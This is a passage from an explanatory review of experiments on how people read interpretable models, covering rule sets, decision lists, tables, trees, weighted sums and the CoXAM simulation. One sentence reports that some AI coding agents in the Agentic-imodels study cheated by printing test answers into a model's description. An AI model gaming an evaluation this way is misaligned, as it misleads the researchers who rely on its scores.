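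An experiment from April 2016, reported in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, tested a concept that does shorten the rules. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues gave 78 cognitive science students short logic programs that defined family relations. Defining "great-grandparent" using only "mother" and "father" takes eight rules, one for each possible chain of mothers and fathers. With a concept for "parent", it takes one rule plus a two-line definition of the concept. The researchers named this concept "p1", so students had to work out for themselves that it meant "parent".

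The students then answered seven questions about each relation. The extra concept did not help in general. The strongest evidence of a benefit was weak (p = 0.09). It came from "great-grandparent", the relation whose definition the concept shortened most, when "mother" and "father" also had meaningless names and students had not yet had to say what the relation was.

Scores differed much more by whether students recognised the relation. Those who correctly identified "ancestor" answered 5.8 of the seven questions correctly on average, compared with 3.1 for those who gave a wrong name. Recognition may not have caused the higher scores, since stronger students may be better at both naming the relation and answering the questions. Asking students to think of a name before they answered had no general benefit.

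### Slower answers, but few extra mistakes

None of the three kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 study. Participants presumably took the extra time they needed, as the instructions encouraged them to. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies that put people under time pressure, and the researchers expect that with a time limit, the complexity that slowed participants down would cause errors instead. The practice questions had also screened out many of the people most likely to make mistakes.

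In the clinical version of the 2018 experiments, people's accuracy fell slightly as lines were added but rose slightly as concepts were added. Narayanan and colleagues wonder whether some kinds of complexity make people concentrate harder. The rise in accuracy with more concepts did not recur in 2019.

The type of question made a clearer difference. People did worse on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions in all six of the 2019 experiments, significantly so in five. In the experiments on size, the odds of a correct counterfactual answer were about a quarter of the odds for simulation in the clinical experiment and a fifth in the recipe experiment, even though a guess on a counterfactual question has a 50% chance of being right. Correct counterfactual answers also took 9 to 21 seconds longer. The researchers think people simulated the rules first and then did the additional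 comparison.

Complexity affected response times in similar ways on all three tasks, so Lage and colleagues propose that researchers could save money by testing only the simulation task. They also suggest using people's ratings of difficulty, which broadly followed response time. However, they caution that Mechanical Turk workers may dislike slow questions because they earn more per hour when they finish faster.

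### Which penalties are worth their cost?

The size penalties that Rudin favours work by having the algorithm minimise a total such as:

error + λ × complexity

The number λ determines how heavily complexity is penalized. Designers also have to choose what to count as complexity, and the timings help with that choice.

Lage and colleagues advise designers to focus on length and on how a model introduces new concepts. They think the field has paid too much attention to overlap between rules, which Lakkaraju and colleagues penalise in their algorithm for learning decision sets. Repeating a condition to make predictions more accurate probably slows the reader by only a few seconds.

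Lage and colleagues treat repeated conditions and overlapping rules as equivalent, but two rules can share a condition without ever applying to the same case. In the alien example, two rules mention "restless", but one applies at home and the other when travelling. Rules that apply to the same case can conflict, so penalizing overlap may be worthwhile even if repeated conditions hardly slow anyone down.

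Cutting a rule set from ten lines to five would have saved these readers 5 or 6 seconds, with no detectable gain in correct answers. If the shorter model is one percentage point less accurate, it seems a poor choice for a loan officer with time to read, though it might suit an emergency ward. The finding about output terms matters less for most classifiers, whose rules end in a single label such as "refuse".

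Designers still commonly measure complexity with simple counts. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) defines the complexity of a rule set as the total number of conditions in all its rules, and sets an upper limit on that total. A rule set that requires "A and B, or C" has a complexity of 3. A repeated condition adds as much to this total as a new one, although the alien experiments suggest that it adds less difficulty for readers than an extra line or concept does.

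### Letting readers choose the model

Researchers can also time readers while choosing the model, instead of guessing which count matters. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to do this with few human tests. Its experiments with people used decision trees, but the method also works for other models.

In the first step, which involves no people, a computer trains a varied collection of models and keeps those that reach a set accuracy. The threshold was 95% for a dataset on whether mushrooms are edible and 80% for census data on whether people earn more than $50,000. The researchers trained 500 trees for each dataset.

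People then do forward simulation with one of the trees. The tree's score is a maximum time minus their average response time, so a tree that people can simulate quickly scores highly. This score acts as a prior, a preference for some models over others that does not depend on how well they fit the data.

Testing hundreds of trees on people would take too long, so the method uses the results for similar trees to estimate each untested tree's response time μ and the uncertainty σ of that estimate. It then tests the tree with the lowest μ − σ. This favours trees that are probably quick to use, but also trees about which little is known.

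The participants were machine learning graduate students and postdocs, nine for the mushroom data and seven for the census data. They answered ten rounds of eight questions. Response times fell in both experiments. One person who took the same quiz ten times got only about 2 seconds faster, so the researchers attribute most of the improvement to better trees rather than practice.

For the mushroom data, the method chose a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, and for the census data it chose the tree that used the fewest features, although it had no access to any of these counts. The best stand-in for readability therefore seemed to depend on the data. Simulations showed that optimising the wrong one could rank the best model far down the list. Measuring the right property on a few cases was often better than measuring the wrong one precisely.

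With so few people, the differences in response time were not statistically significant, and the single search for each dataset could have ended where it did partly by chance. In an earlier pilot study on Mechanical Turk, average times for two trees were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, and times varied so much between people that the researchers gave up on using the site for this purpose.

This result is compatible with the alien experiments, even though the ranking there was the same for recipes and medicines. Those two versions had identical logic and differed only in wording and apparent stakes, so the ranking could still differ for rules learned from different data.

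### Recent tests

No study in 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly retested the ranking of concepts, size and repetition with people. The closest recent work concerns familiar concepts. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media feeds ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants had to infer how the algorithm worked from the order of the posts and predict which of two new posts it would rank higher.

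People's predictions were most accurate when the algorithm followed a single concept they already knew and applied it as they would. If any of these conditions failed, accuracy was close to chance, even for some algorithms that only counted words. An algorithm built on a large language model could be predictable if it met all three. This fits the suspicion that an unfamiliar concept, such as "windy" for coughing, is a burden in a way that a familiar one is not. It doesn't show how much harder a familiar concept makes a written rule to follow, because these participants had no rules to read.

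In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a language model in place of human readers. GPT-4o read models printed as text and answered questions about them, including simulation and counterfactual questions like those in the alien experiments. AI coding agents then used GPT-4o's scores to design new types of model. Some of the agents cheated by printing the answers to the test questions in the model's description. Singh and colleagues wanted models that AI agents could read, and they say it is unclear how well the score measures readability for humans.

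*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that language models used in this way can predict answers without using the explanations they are meant to test. If a language model can predict the answer from what it learned about the subject in training, a correct prediction is not evidence that the explanation was clear.

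## Does it matter whether rules are laid out as a set, a list, a table or a tree?

The alien experiments varied the content of a decision set and kept its format the same. Researchers can also write the same logic in several formats. For example, the loan tree from earlier, which tests income first and then either debt or late payments, could be rewritten as a set, a list or a table.

As a decision set, this takes two rules and a default:

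- If income is at least 40 thousand and debt is below 20 thousand, approve.
- If income is below 40 thousand and there are no late payments, approve.
- If neither rule applies, refuse.

It can also be a decision list:

- If income is below 40 thousand and there is a late payment, refuse.
- Else, if income is below 40 thousand, approve.
- Else, if debt is below 20 thousand, approve.
- Else, refuse.

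A decision table gives each input a column and each combination that matters a row:

| Income | Debt | Late payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 thousand or more | Below 20 thousand | Any number | Approve |
| 40 thousand or more | 20 thousand or more | Any number | Refuse |
| Below 40 thousand | Any amount | None | Approve |
| Below 40 thousand | Any amount | One or more | Refuse |

The applicant from earlier earns 30 thousand, owes 10 thousand and has one late payment. With the tree, a reader answers two questions and reaches "refuse". With the table, the reader looks for the matching row, which is the last one. With the list, the first rule applies and the reader can stop. With the set, the reader has to check both rules, find that neither applies, and use the default.

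The list's third rule, for example, can mislead because it doesn't state that it only covers people who earn at least 40 thousand. Someone who read that rule by itself would expect an approval, because the applicant owes less than 20 thousand.

A decision set is harder to use when its rules overlap. The two loan rules can't overlap, because one requires a high income and the other a low one. But if a set contained "if debt is below 20 thousand, approve" and "if there is a late payment, refuse", this applicant would satisfy both, and the reader would need a way to choose between them. In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the rule with the higher F1 score, which combines how often a rule is right with how many of the relevant cases it catches. A reader can't work out that score from the rules.

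The formats also differ in how easily readers can use them to answer a broader question, such as who gets a loan. Readers of the set or the table collect the entries marked "approve". Readers of the tree trace the branches back from each approval, and readers of the list have to add the unstated exceptions to each approving rule. A format may therefore work well in an experiment about single cases but badly in one about whole groups.

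### Decision sets against decision lists

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared a decision set with a decision list in a study of 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford, who already knew how if-then and if-then-else rules work. Each student saw only one of the two models. Both were learned from the records of about 150,000 patients, each with one of six diseases. The researchers' own algorithm produced the decision set, and the decision list came from Bayesian Decision Lists, an existing method that also favours a small number of short rules.

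Ten of the twelve questions were true-or-false. Each gave a few facts about an imaginary patient, and the student had to decide whether they were enough to be certain that the patient had a particular disease. Suppose a rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over who have a respiratory illness. A student told only that the patient smokes and has a respiratory illness should answer no, because the patient's age is missing.

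For the other two questions, participants had to use the rules to write a short paragraph describing all the patients with a given disease. Two evaluators graded each paragraph, counting it as correct only if it explained every rule for that disease and accurately reflected how the model combined its rules.

| Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
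| Time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time for a true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

The gap between 81% and 17% is far too large to be due to sampling error, but some of the other figures are less certain. The 47 students wrote 94 descriptions, of which 84 remained after the researchers dropped those on which the evaluators disagreed. If the two groups were about the same size, only about seven descriptions of the list were correct, so the averages of 397 seconds and 121 words come from very few answers. The difference of 8 seconds on the true-or-false questions is borderline, at about twice its standard error.

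The students' mistakes suggest why the gap was so large. In both groups, students usually described a disease as a collection of separate possible conditions. This works for a decision set, but a rule in a decision list applies only to patients not covered by an earlier rule. In an example list in the paper, the second, fourth and sixth rules assign depression, so a correct description of the sixth has to exclude every patient covered by the first five. Students often left out such exclusions. Some mentioned other diseases instead, writing for instance that a patient without lung cancer is likely to have depression.

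### How much of the gap comes from the format?

The two groups read models with different logic, so the format was not the only thing that changed.

The researchers had designed their algorithm to produce sets that were easy to read. It looks for the set with the highest weighted total of seven scores. Two reward accuracy. The other five reward having few rules, having few conditions in them, avoiding overlap between rules for the same disease, avoiding overlap between rules for different diseases, and including at least one rule for every disease. On the medical data, the algorithm produced 12 rules averaging 3.2 conditions each. Without the scores for few rules and few conditions, the average rose to 6.9.

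Other algorithms can produce much less readable sets. CN2, an older method for learning decision sets, produced 38 rules from the same data, with an average of 9.8 conditions each. Students might have done better with the decision list than with that set, but none of them had to describe a disease from it.

The Bayesian list had 11 rules, about as many as the researchers' set. Lakkaraju and colleagues give its average rule length as 8.5 conditions, which makes it look far wordier. But they count every condition in the rules above as part of each rule, because a reader has to take them into account. If the rules were all about equally long, each had only about 1.4 conditions of its own, and the whole list had about 16, compared with 38 in the set. So the students with the list probably did worse despite having less to read, which is better evidence that format matters than the published rule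 lengths are.

Other differences favoured the set. The list had no rules for two of the six diseases, both rare blood cancers. It therefore had nearly three rules for each disease it covered, compared with two in the set, and a description of a disease had to cover all of its rules. The marking may also have been more lenient towards the set. The published guidelines require students to respect the list's if-then-else structure but don't mention tie-breaks. In the paper's example set, a patient can satisfy both a rule for lung cancer and a rule for depression. Students could apparently ignore this overlap and still get full marks, but they would lose marks for ignoring the order of the list.

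The "else" structure therefore probably misleads people who try to describe a whole group, since the typical mistake with the list isn't possible with a set. The size of the effect is specific to these two models and to a task that is especially hard with a list. The students never did an ordinary forward simulation, which means working out the model's output from all the facts about one patient. A list might do quite well on that task, because the reader can stop at the first rule that applies.

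### Tables, trees and two kinds of rule

In an earlier experiment, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary decision trees, in which every question has two possible answers, and with two kinds of rule. Propositional rules, like the loan rules above, test inputs one at a time, while oblique rules test a weighted combination of inputs. For example, the lender's weighted score from earlier becomes an oblique rule when written as "if 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − late payments is at least 1, approve", with income and debt in thousands.

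*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which participants classified a case, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. Participants were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident in their answers when they used decision tables, which they also voted the easiest format to use.

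The tables were single-hit, meaning that exactly one entry applies to any case, as in the loan table. A reader of such a table doesn't have to break ties or keep track of exceptions implied by earlier rules. Tables may also make it easier to see whether two models are equivalent, because a reader can compare two tables with the same columns row by row. The loan tree could start with late payments and still give the same decisions, but it would look quite different, and a reader would have to follow every branch to confirm this.

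The participants were business students who had never used any of the formats, and the models had only two possible outcomes. The result is good evidence of how beginners handle simple classifications, but weaker evidence of how analysts who have worked with trees for years would perform, or how people would handle a model that chooses between six diseases.

The best format was a table, a tree or text, depending on the experiment. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) summarise two older experiments in *Visualizing Rule Sets*. In 1986, Vessey and Weber compared trees, tables and structured if-then-else text, and found that people did best with the text when identifying the conditions for a particular action. In 1992, Subramanian and colleagues asked people to apply investment strategies, and found that trees were better than tables for interpreting conditional logic.

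These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the tasks and tables differed. The 1992 experiment used a hierarchical table rather than a single-hit one. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* suggests another possible reason. Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 data-mining novices and experts 98 questions about trees. They varied the number of endings in a tree, the number of branches at each split, and how far down people had to read to find the answer. This last property, which they call question depth, mattered most.

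The number of questions a tree needs to settle each case could easily affect how it compares with other formats. Friedler and colleagues' example tree takes five questions to settle one case and ten to settle another. The same tree would look easy to use in an experiment where most cases take few questions, and slow in one where most take many. The work of reading a table probably depends less on which row contains the answer.

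*Investigating the impact of representation features on decision model comprehension* calls the earlier findings partly inconclusive and examines the individual features that distinguish formats, rather than ranking whole formats. A table and a tree differ in many ways at once, including whether the inputs line up in columns, whether lines connect the tests, and how often a condition is repeated. If people read one faster, comparing the two can't show which feature was responsible.

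### Lining up the conditions in a rule set

In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021), Yuan and colleagues took this approach with rule sets. They identified four things a designer can change without altering the logic: whether conditions on the same input line up in a column, the order of the inputs, the order of the rules, and whether values appear as words or graphics. Their experiment tested alignment and graphics, and kept the order of the rules and inputs the same for all participants.

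The researchers recruited 338 people online and analysed the answers of 303. Everyone worked with the same 18 rules, learned from data on diabetes. Together the rules used eight inputs, and each rule had at most three conditions and predicted a high or low risk. In a pilot study, people had guessed the answers from what they knew about diabetes, so the researchers renamed inputs such as age and body mass index after minerals and invented a disease.

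One group read the rules as ordinary text, with the conditions one after another, so calcium might come first in one rule and third in the next. The other three groups saw a grid with a column for each mineral. One grid used symbols for low, medium and high, another showed the value by the position and colour of a small mark, and the third combined both.

Participants answered two types of question. In one, they started from the conditions, for example by finding the rules that matched a person with high calcium and naming the most common prediction among them. In the other, they started from the outcome, for example by finding the most common value of magnesium among the rules that predicted high risk. People who read the rules as ordinary text took about 40 seconds per question for either type. The table below compares the three grids with ordinary text.

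| Grid | Seconds saved, starting from conditions | Change in accuracy | Seconds saved, starting from the outcome | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 18.4 | +3 points | 7.4 | 0 |
| Graphics | 19.4 | +2 points | 11.5 | −2 points |
| Symbols and graphics | 18.6 | +2 points | 9.9 | +1 point |

Alignment alone nearly halved the time people took on questions that started from the conditions. Adding graphics made almost no further difference on those questions, but saved about 4 seconds on questions that started from the outcome. Combining symbols and graphics was slightly slower than using graphics alone, perhaps because people also spent time reading the symbols. Yuan and colleagues had expected the combination to be the fastest.

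The researchers explain the effect of alignment by breaking the task into steps. To find the rules about calcium, a reader has to search every line of ordinary text for the word, but only has to look down one column of a grid. The remaining steps, checking the value and comparing the predictions, are much the same in both layouts. Alignment may have helped less with questions about the outcome partly because all four versions grouped the high-risk rules together, which also helped readers of ordinary text.

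Accuracy hardly changed, but it had little room to improve. On questions that started from the conditions, nearly all answers were correct in every group. Yuan and colleagues designed the tasks to measure speed and predicted that accuracy would stay the same. Participants also had to pass a test on reading the rules before continuing. As with the aliens, a layout that only slowed these participants down might cause people in a hurry to make mistakes.

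People given grids were slightly more confident than people given ordinary text about questions that started from the conditions, by about a quarter of a point or less on a five-point scale. The researchers had expected the opposite, because ordinary text was familiar. The unfamiliar layout didn't seem to lower people's confidence, at least after a four-minute video and some practice.

All of the questions required people to compare rules, which columns make easier. A grid has disadvantages for reading a single rule, because it takes up more space and, with eight columns, may put two conditions that belong together far apart. The experiment didn't test how well people read single rules, or whether they could work out the model's prediction for a person. That prediction may differ from the most common one among the matching rules, because it also depends on which rules apply once all the inputs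 are known and on how the model resolves conflicts.

### Comparisons that are still missing

Of the format changes in these experiments, putting conditions in columns has the best support. Yuan and colleagues changed only the layout, so the time saved can't be due to a simpler model. The success of decision tables in 2011 fits this result, because a grid of rules is almost a decision table. The main difference is that several rows of the grid may apply to the same person. Aligning conditions in columns is an easy improvement for anyone who publishes a rule set and has room for the columns.

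No comparable study has tested the case for decision sets over decision lists. A clean experiment would show some people a list and others a set that makes the same predictions, and would ask about single cases as well as whole groups. No one seems to have done this as of 2026. Graphics without alignment are also untested, because Yuan and colleagues used graphics only in grids. No study has compared a grid of overlapping rules with a tree that makes the same predictions. Lakkaraju and colleagues write that people consider lists easier to interpret than trees, but they did not show the students in their study any trees.

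A list and a set that make identical predictions would still differ in length, because the set has to state the exceptions that "else" implies in the list. In the loan example, this adds only a few words, since the list's first two rules together cover everyone who earns less than 40 thousand. With eleven rules about diseases, the last rule could need a dozen extra conditions. The list is shorter because readers have to work out those conditions themselves, so an experiment that forced both formats to the same length would remove part of the difference it was meant to measure.

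## Are rules or numerical weights easier to reason with?

Sets, lists, tables and trees are ways of writing rules. A designer who wants a readable model can also choose a weighted sum, which has no thresholds to check but requires arithmetic. In the 2019 worksheet experiment, people made fewer mistakes with trees than with logistic regressions, but those using the regressions were expected to write down the product of each weight and its input. Someone who sees a table of weights on a screen can round the numbers, skip the small ones, or not calculate at all.

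In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied what people do when they have that freedom. They first asked 24 students to think aloud while using a tree and a table of weights, then tested 340 people online.

The trees and weights in this study were explanations of a black box. The researchers trained a small neural network with six inputs on each of two public datasets. One network sorted wines into low and high quality from measurements such as alcohol and sulphates, and classified 85.0% of new cases correctly. The other sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and classified 78.2% correctly. The researchers then approximated each network with a decision tree and a logistic regression. Participants predicted the network's output on test cases chosen so that each approximation agreed with the network on 90% of them. Someone who applied the tree or the weights perfectly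 would therefore score about 90%.

The inputs kept their everyday names, but the researchers called the outcomes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people would be less likely to answer from what they knew about poisonous mushrooms. They drew the tree as a flow chart. The table of weights listed each input with its value, a bar showing whether that value was high or low, and its weight. A positive total meant Type 2 and a negative total meant Type 1, so nobody had to calculate a probability.

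### Seven ways of reasoning

Each of the 24 students used both forms, for either wines or mushrooms. The researchers sorted their remarks into seven strategies, three for forward simulation and four for the counterfactual task. They didn't report scores, because the experimenters had guided the students to some extent.

Some students used the weights to calculate an approximate score. The loan score from earlier, for example, was −1 + 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 1 × late payments, with income and debt in thousands, and the lender approved the loan if the score was at least 0. For someone who earns 82 thousand, owes 13 thousand and has one late payment, the exact score is −1 + 8.2 − 2.6 − 1 = 3.6. With rounded numbers it is −1 + 8 − 3 − 1 = 3, so the decision is the same. For someone who earns 47 thousand, owes 19 thousand and has no late payments, the exact score is −1 + 4.7 − 3.8 = −0.1,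 which means refusal, but the rounded score is −1 + 5 − 4 = 0, which means approval. One student said that totals close to 0 were hard to decide for this reason. Students also saved effort by ignoring inputs that contributed little, such as the pH of a wine.

Other students used what the researchers call feature attribution. They remembered which inputs counted for each outcome and looked at the bars to see which values were unusually high or low. The applicant who earns 82 thousand would have a long bar for income, which counts in favour, and a short one for debt, which counts against, so the answer is approval. One student, without multiplying anything, predicted Type 2 for a wine with high alcohol, low pH and a low "vinegar taint" (acetic acid). This method is less useful when a high income comes with a high debt, since the person then needs to know which matters more. Students gradually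 learned the relative importance of inputs from feedback. After a mistake, one concluded that sulphates must matter more than they had thought.

Students given the tree traced a path through it. One had a wine with 13% alcohol, above the first threshold of 11. Its vinegar taint was below 0.56 and its sulphates, at 0.77, were above 0.5, so the answer was Type 2. When the tree was hidden, students tried to trace it from memory. One remembered a path that tested alcohol against 11, then vinegar taint against 0.33, then alcohol again against 9.8. Another compared a value with 0.56, then realised the threshold at that point was 0.72.

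In the counterfactual task, students had to change one input, by as little as possible, so that the network would give the other answer. They did this in four ways:

- **Working backwards through the sum.** One student saw a total of 290 and a weight of 90 on a mushroom's height. Dividing 290 by 90 gives a little over 3, so the student reduced the height by 4. Nobody managed this when the weights were hidden.
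- **Adjusting by feel.** Students picked an input that they remembered as important, such as the width of a mushroom, and moved it until they thought that the answer would change.
- **Crossing a threshold in the tree.** Some students always changed the input at the top of the tree, and others changed the last one on the path.
- **Repeating an earlier change.** A student who had raised the alcohol in one wine might simply do so again in the next.

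All four can fail. An input with a large weight may have too narrow a range to change the prediction. One student lowered a wine's alcohol to its minimum and found that the total was still positive. Crossing the first threshold in a tree sends the case down another branch, which may end in the same answer. In the loan tree, someone with an income of 30 thousand, a debt of 25 thousand and a late payment would still be refused if their income rose to 40 thousand, because the tree would then test the debt.

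### What 340 people got right

Bin Rawshan and colleagues recruited people for the online experiment through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They excluded about 300 people who failed a short comprehension test, nearly half of everyone who took it. The results therefore describe people who understand such displays fairly quickly.

Each participant used the tree, the weights, or one of the two chosen at random for each case. They did 40 forward simulations, learning the network's answer after each one, and then 40 counterfactual tasks without feedback. In both sessions, the explanation was visible for some cases and hidden for others. The table below lists the three clear differences between the tree and the weights.

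| Task | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation, mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Forward simulation, wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Counterfactual task, wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

The researchers reported only differences with a p-value below 0.005. No other comparison between the tree and the weights reached that level, and neither form was better overall.

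The size of the explanation made no significant difference, but the range of sizes tested was narrow. Trees had two or three levels, and the table had three or six nonzero weights. By comparison, some cases in the 2019 tree passed through ten questions.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues give two possible reasons for the tree's success with mushrooms. The larger mushroom tree had two fewer endings than the larger wine tree, and the mushroom data had more relationships that a straight line fits badly. But a bad fit can't fully explain the result, because the researchers had chosen cases in which the weights gave the same answer as the network 90% of the time. People who saw the weights scored 65.6%, far below what they would have scored by doing the sum correctly, so most of that gap must come from how they used the weights.

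The wine counterfactuals need even more careful interpretation, because an answer counted as correct if it changed the network's output, whether or not it changed the explanation's. The 90% agreement applied to the original cases, not to the cases participants made by changing an input. In the researchers' simulations with the wine tree visible, crossing one of its thresholds changed the tree's own answer 61% of the time but the network's only 33% of the time. With the weights, the two strategies based on the sum changed the explanation's answer 56% to 57% of the time and the network's 47% to 50%. So people with the tree may have reasoned just as well as people with the weights, but from thresholds in the wrong place. The instruction to change the input as little as possible probably made this worse, since it encouraged people to stop just past the threshold. The result might have been quite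 different if the tree had been the model itself, as it is for a transparent model.

People did worse on counterfactual tasks than on forward simulation, as they had in the alien experiments. The percentages aren't directly comparable, however, because a random guess has a 50% chance of being right in forward simulation, and a random change to an input doesn't have the same chance of success in a counterfactual task.

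### Remembering a model that is out of sight

A loan officer may study a model during training and then have to predict its decisions without looking at it. People who had used the tree were much less accurate at this when it was hidden. Their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Accuracy did not differ significantly between visible and hidden cases for people who had used the weights or the mixture.

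Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that rules are harder to recall than to read, whereas people can absorb weights. Scores clearly fell when people had to remember a tree instead of looking at it. The steady scores with weights could mean either that people remembered the weights well or that they made little use of them even when they could see them. The second explanation seems plausible for mushrooms, where people looking at the weights scored 65.6%, hardly better than people trying to remember a tree.

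This is harder to settle because participants learned the network's answer after every forward simulation, so they could have worked out that strong wines tend to be Type 2 without any explanation. Every participant saw some explanations, so the experiment didn't measure how much people learn from feedback alone. The tutorial for the weights also told participants to focus on inputs that usually contribute a lot and to check whether their bars were very long or short. This shortcut is close to judging by sign and size, a strategy that works from memory. The tutorial for the tree included no comparable advice.

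The structure of a tree still gives a good reason to expect the difference. A person tracing three questions from memory needs the input, threshold and correct branch for each, plus the final label, which makes ten facts. If they have an independent 95% chance of remembering each fact, they will remember all ten only about 60% of the time. Someone who forgets one weight out of six can still add up the other five, and will often get the right answer if the missing one is small. Even a person who remembers only that alcohol counts towards Type 2 can base a guess on that.

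Linear models may also be easy to remember partly because they use the same weights for every case. *Incremental XAI* (2024) tested explanations that give one general set of weights for typical cases and a few adjustments for special ones. People found these more memorable than explanations with separate weights for each case, and recalled and understood them better.

### A simulated reader

To explain the results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a three-part computer simulation of a person using a tree or a table of weights.

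The first part is memory. CoXAM stores each weight as one item, and stores a tree as separate items for inputs, thresholds, branches and labels. Each item has an activation A, which determines whether the simulated person can recall it:

A = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …) − m + noise

The t's are the times since each earlier use of the item, and m is the number of ways the item fails to match what the person is looking for. If someone used a weight 4 seconds ago and 16 seconds ago, the sum is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and its logarithm is about −0.29. If the only use was 16 seconds ago, the logarithm is about −1.39. With a recall threshold of −1, no mismatches and no noise, the person would remember the weight in the first case and forget it in the second. The mismatch term lets the simulated person confuse similar items, such as two thresholds for alcohol in the same tree.

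The second part turns uncertain evidence into a choice. For an approximate calculation, the strength of the evidence is the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of the contributions. Contributions of 5 and −1 total 4, and their sizes add up to 6, so the strength is 4/6, or 0.67. Contributions of 5 and −4 have a strength of 1/9, or 0.11. For a tree, the evidence is stronger when the values are further from the thresholds. Weak evidence makes the simulated person slower and more likely to choose wrongly. CoXAM also answers at random 5% of the time, to allow for slips.

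The third part chooses a strategy by weighing accuracy against time:

value = probability of being right − γ × seconds needed

Here γ is the penalty for each second, which can differ from person to person. In the wine simulations with the explanation visible, tracing the tree was right 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds, while judging by sign and size was right 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds. If the penalty is 0.02, the value is 0.721 − 0.174 = 0.547 for tracing and 0.755 − 0.224 = 0.531 for judging, so the simulated person traces the tree. If the penalty is 0.01, the values are 0.634 and 0.643, so the simulated person judges by sign and size. CoXAM doesn't have these figures in advance. A small neural network, which the researchers trained on other datasets, learns by trial and error which strategy tends to have the higher value.

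When CoXAM simulated people who saw a mixture of trees and weights, it mostly traced the tree, even for wine, because this was quicker. The researchers take this as a sign that effort matters as well as accuracy. But the preference for trees depends partly on their assumption that reading an item takes 1 second and a mental calculation takes 2, and they did not try to match participants' actual response times.

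### How well the simulation fits

The researchers adjusted three settings of CoXAM to match each participant's answers. On forward simulation, CoXAM's average accuracy in the 12 combinations of dataset, form and visibility typically differed from the participants' by 1.8 percentage points. On the counterfactual task, the typical difference was 5.5 points. These matches are close, but the researchers compared CoXAM with the same people whose answers they had used to adjust it, so the results don't show how well it would predict a new group.

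CoXAM did less well at predicting individual answers. The researchers measured this with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each adjustable setting to a measure of how badly a model fits, so lower scores are better. For forward simulation, CoXAM scored between 48.8 and 54.1, better than nearly all of the simpler models in the comparison. However, a model that treats all 40 answers as coin tosses scores about 55.5 (2 × 40 × ln 2), and most of the simpler models did worse than that. For people who used the mushroom tree, a simpler model that followed the tree with occasional random errors did better than CoXAM, scoring 47.1 compared with 52.5.

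A good fit also doesn't prove that people used the strategies in the simulation. A participant who answers "Type 2" may have done a rough sum, compared some bars, or remembered a similar wine. CoXAM attributes about 43% of the counterfactual answers in the tree group to repeating an earlier change, but nobody observed participants doing this in the online experiment.

CoXAM tended to use approximate calculation for mushrooms and to judge by the weights' sign and size for wine, where its approximate calculations were right only 48.1% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the mushroom weights being smaller and so easier to work with. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which one student remembered a mushroom weight of −500 and another had to divide by 90.

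Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to form hypotheses and then testing them on people. *CoAX* (2026) describes a similar simulation, also based on interviews about how people reason. It is meant to help researchers find out why an explanation isn't working and run fewer expensive experiments. A simulation can be useful for both purposes even if it doesn't accurately represent how people think.

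### Why earlier comparisons disagree

Two earlier studies compared rules and weights as explanations of a black box and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Both used LIME for the weights and anchors for the rules. LIME fits a small weighted sum to the black box's behaviour around one case. An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions make the black box's prediction nearly certain, whatever the other inputs are. For example, a black box that rates film reviews might almost always predict "positive" when a review contains both "not" and "bad".

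In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students looked at ten of a black-box model's predictions about people's incomes or about rearrest after prison. They then saw two explanations, one at a time, and after each predicted the model's output for ten new people. The researchers told them to answer only if they were very confident and to choose "I don't know" otherwise.

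| Data | Explanations seen | Form | Cases answered | Right when answered | Right out of all cases | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | Weights | 89% | 68% | 61% | 28.5 |
| Income | 1 | Rules | 43% | 100% | 43% | 13.0 |
| Income | 2 | Weights | 79% | 90% | 71% | 37.8 |
| Income | 2 | Rules | 62% | 87% | 54% | 10.5 |
| Rearrest | 1 | Weights | 55% | 98% | 54% | 24.6 |
| Rearrest | 1 | Rules | 25% | 98% | 24% | 14.4 |
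| Rearrest | 2 | Weights | 63% | 73% | 46% | 24.4 |
| Rearrest | 2 | Rules | 45% | 96% | 43% | 19.2 |

Ribeiro and colleagues mainly emphasize how often people were right when they answered. On this measure, people with rules did far better than people with weights in two of the four comparisons and about the same in the other two. They were also faster in all four. Multiplying the share of cases answered by the share of those answers that were right gives the share of all cases answered correctly. This was higher for people with weights in all four comparisons, because people with rules so often said that they didn't know.

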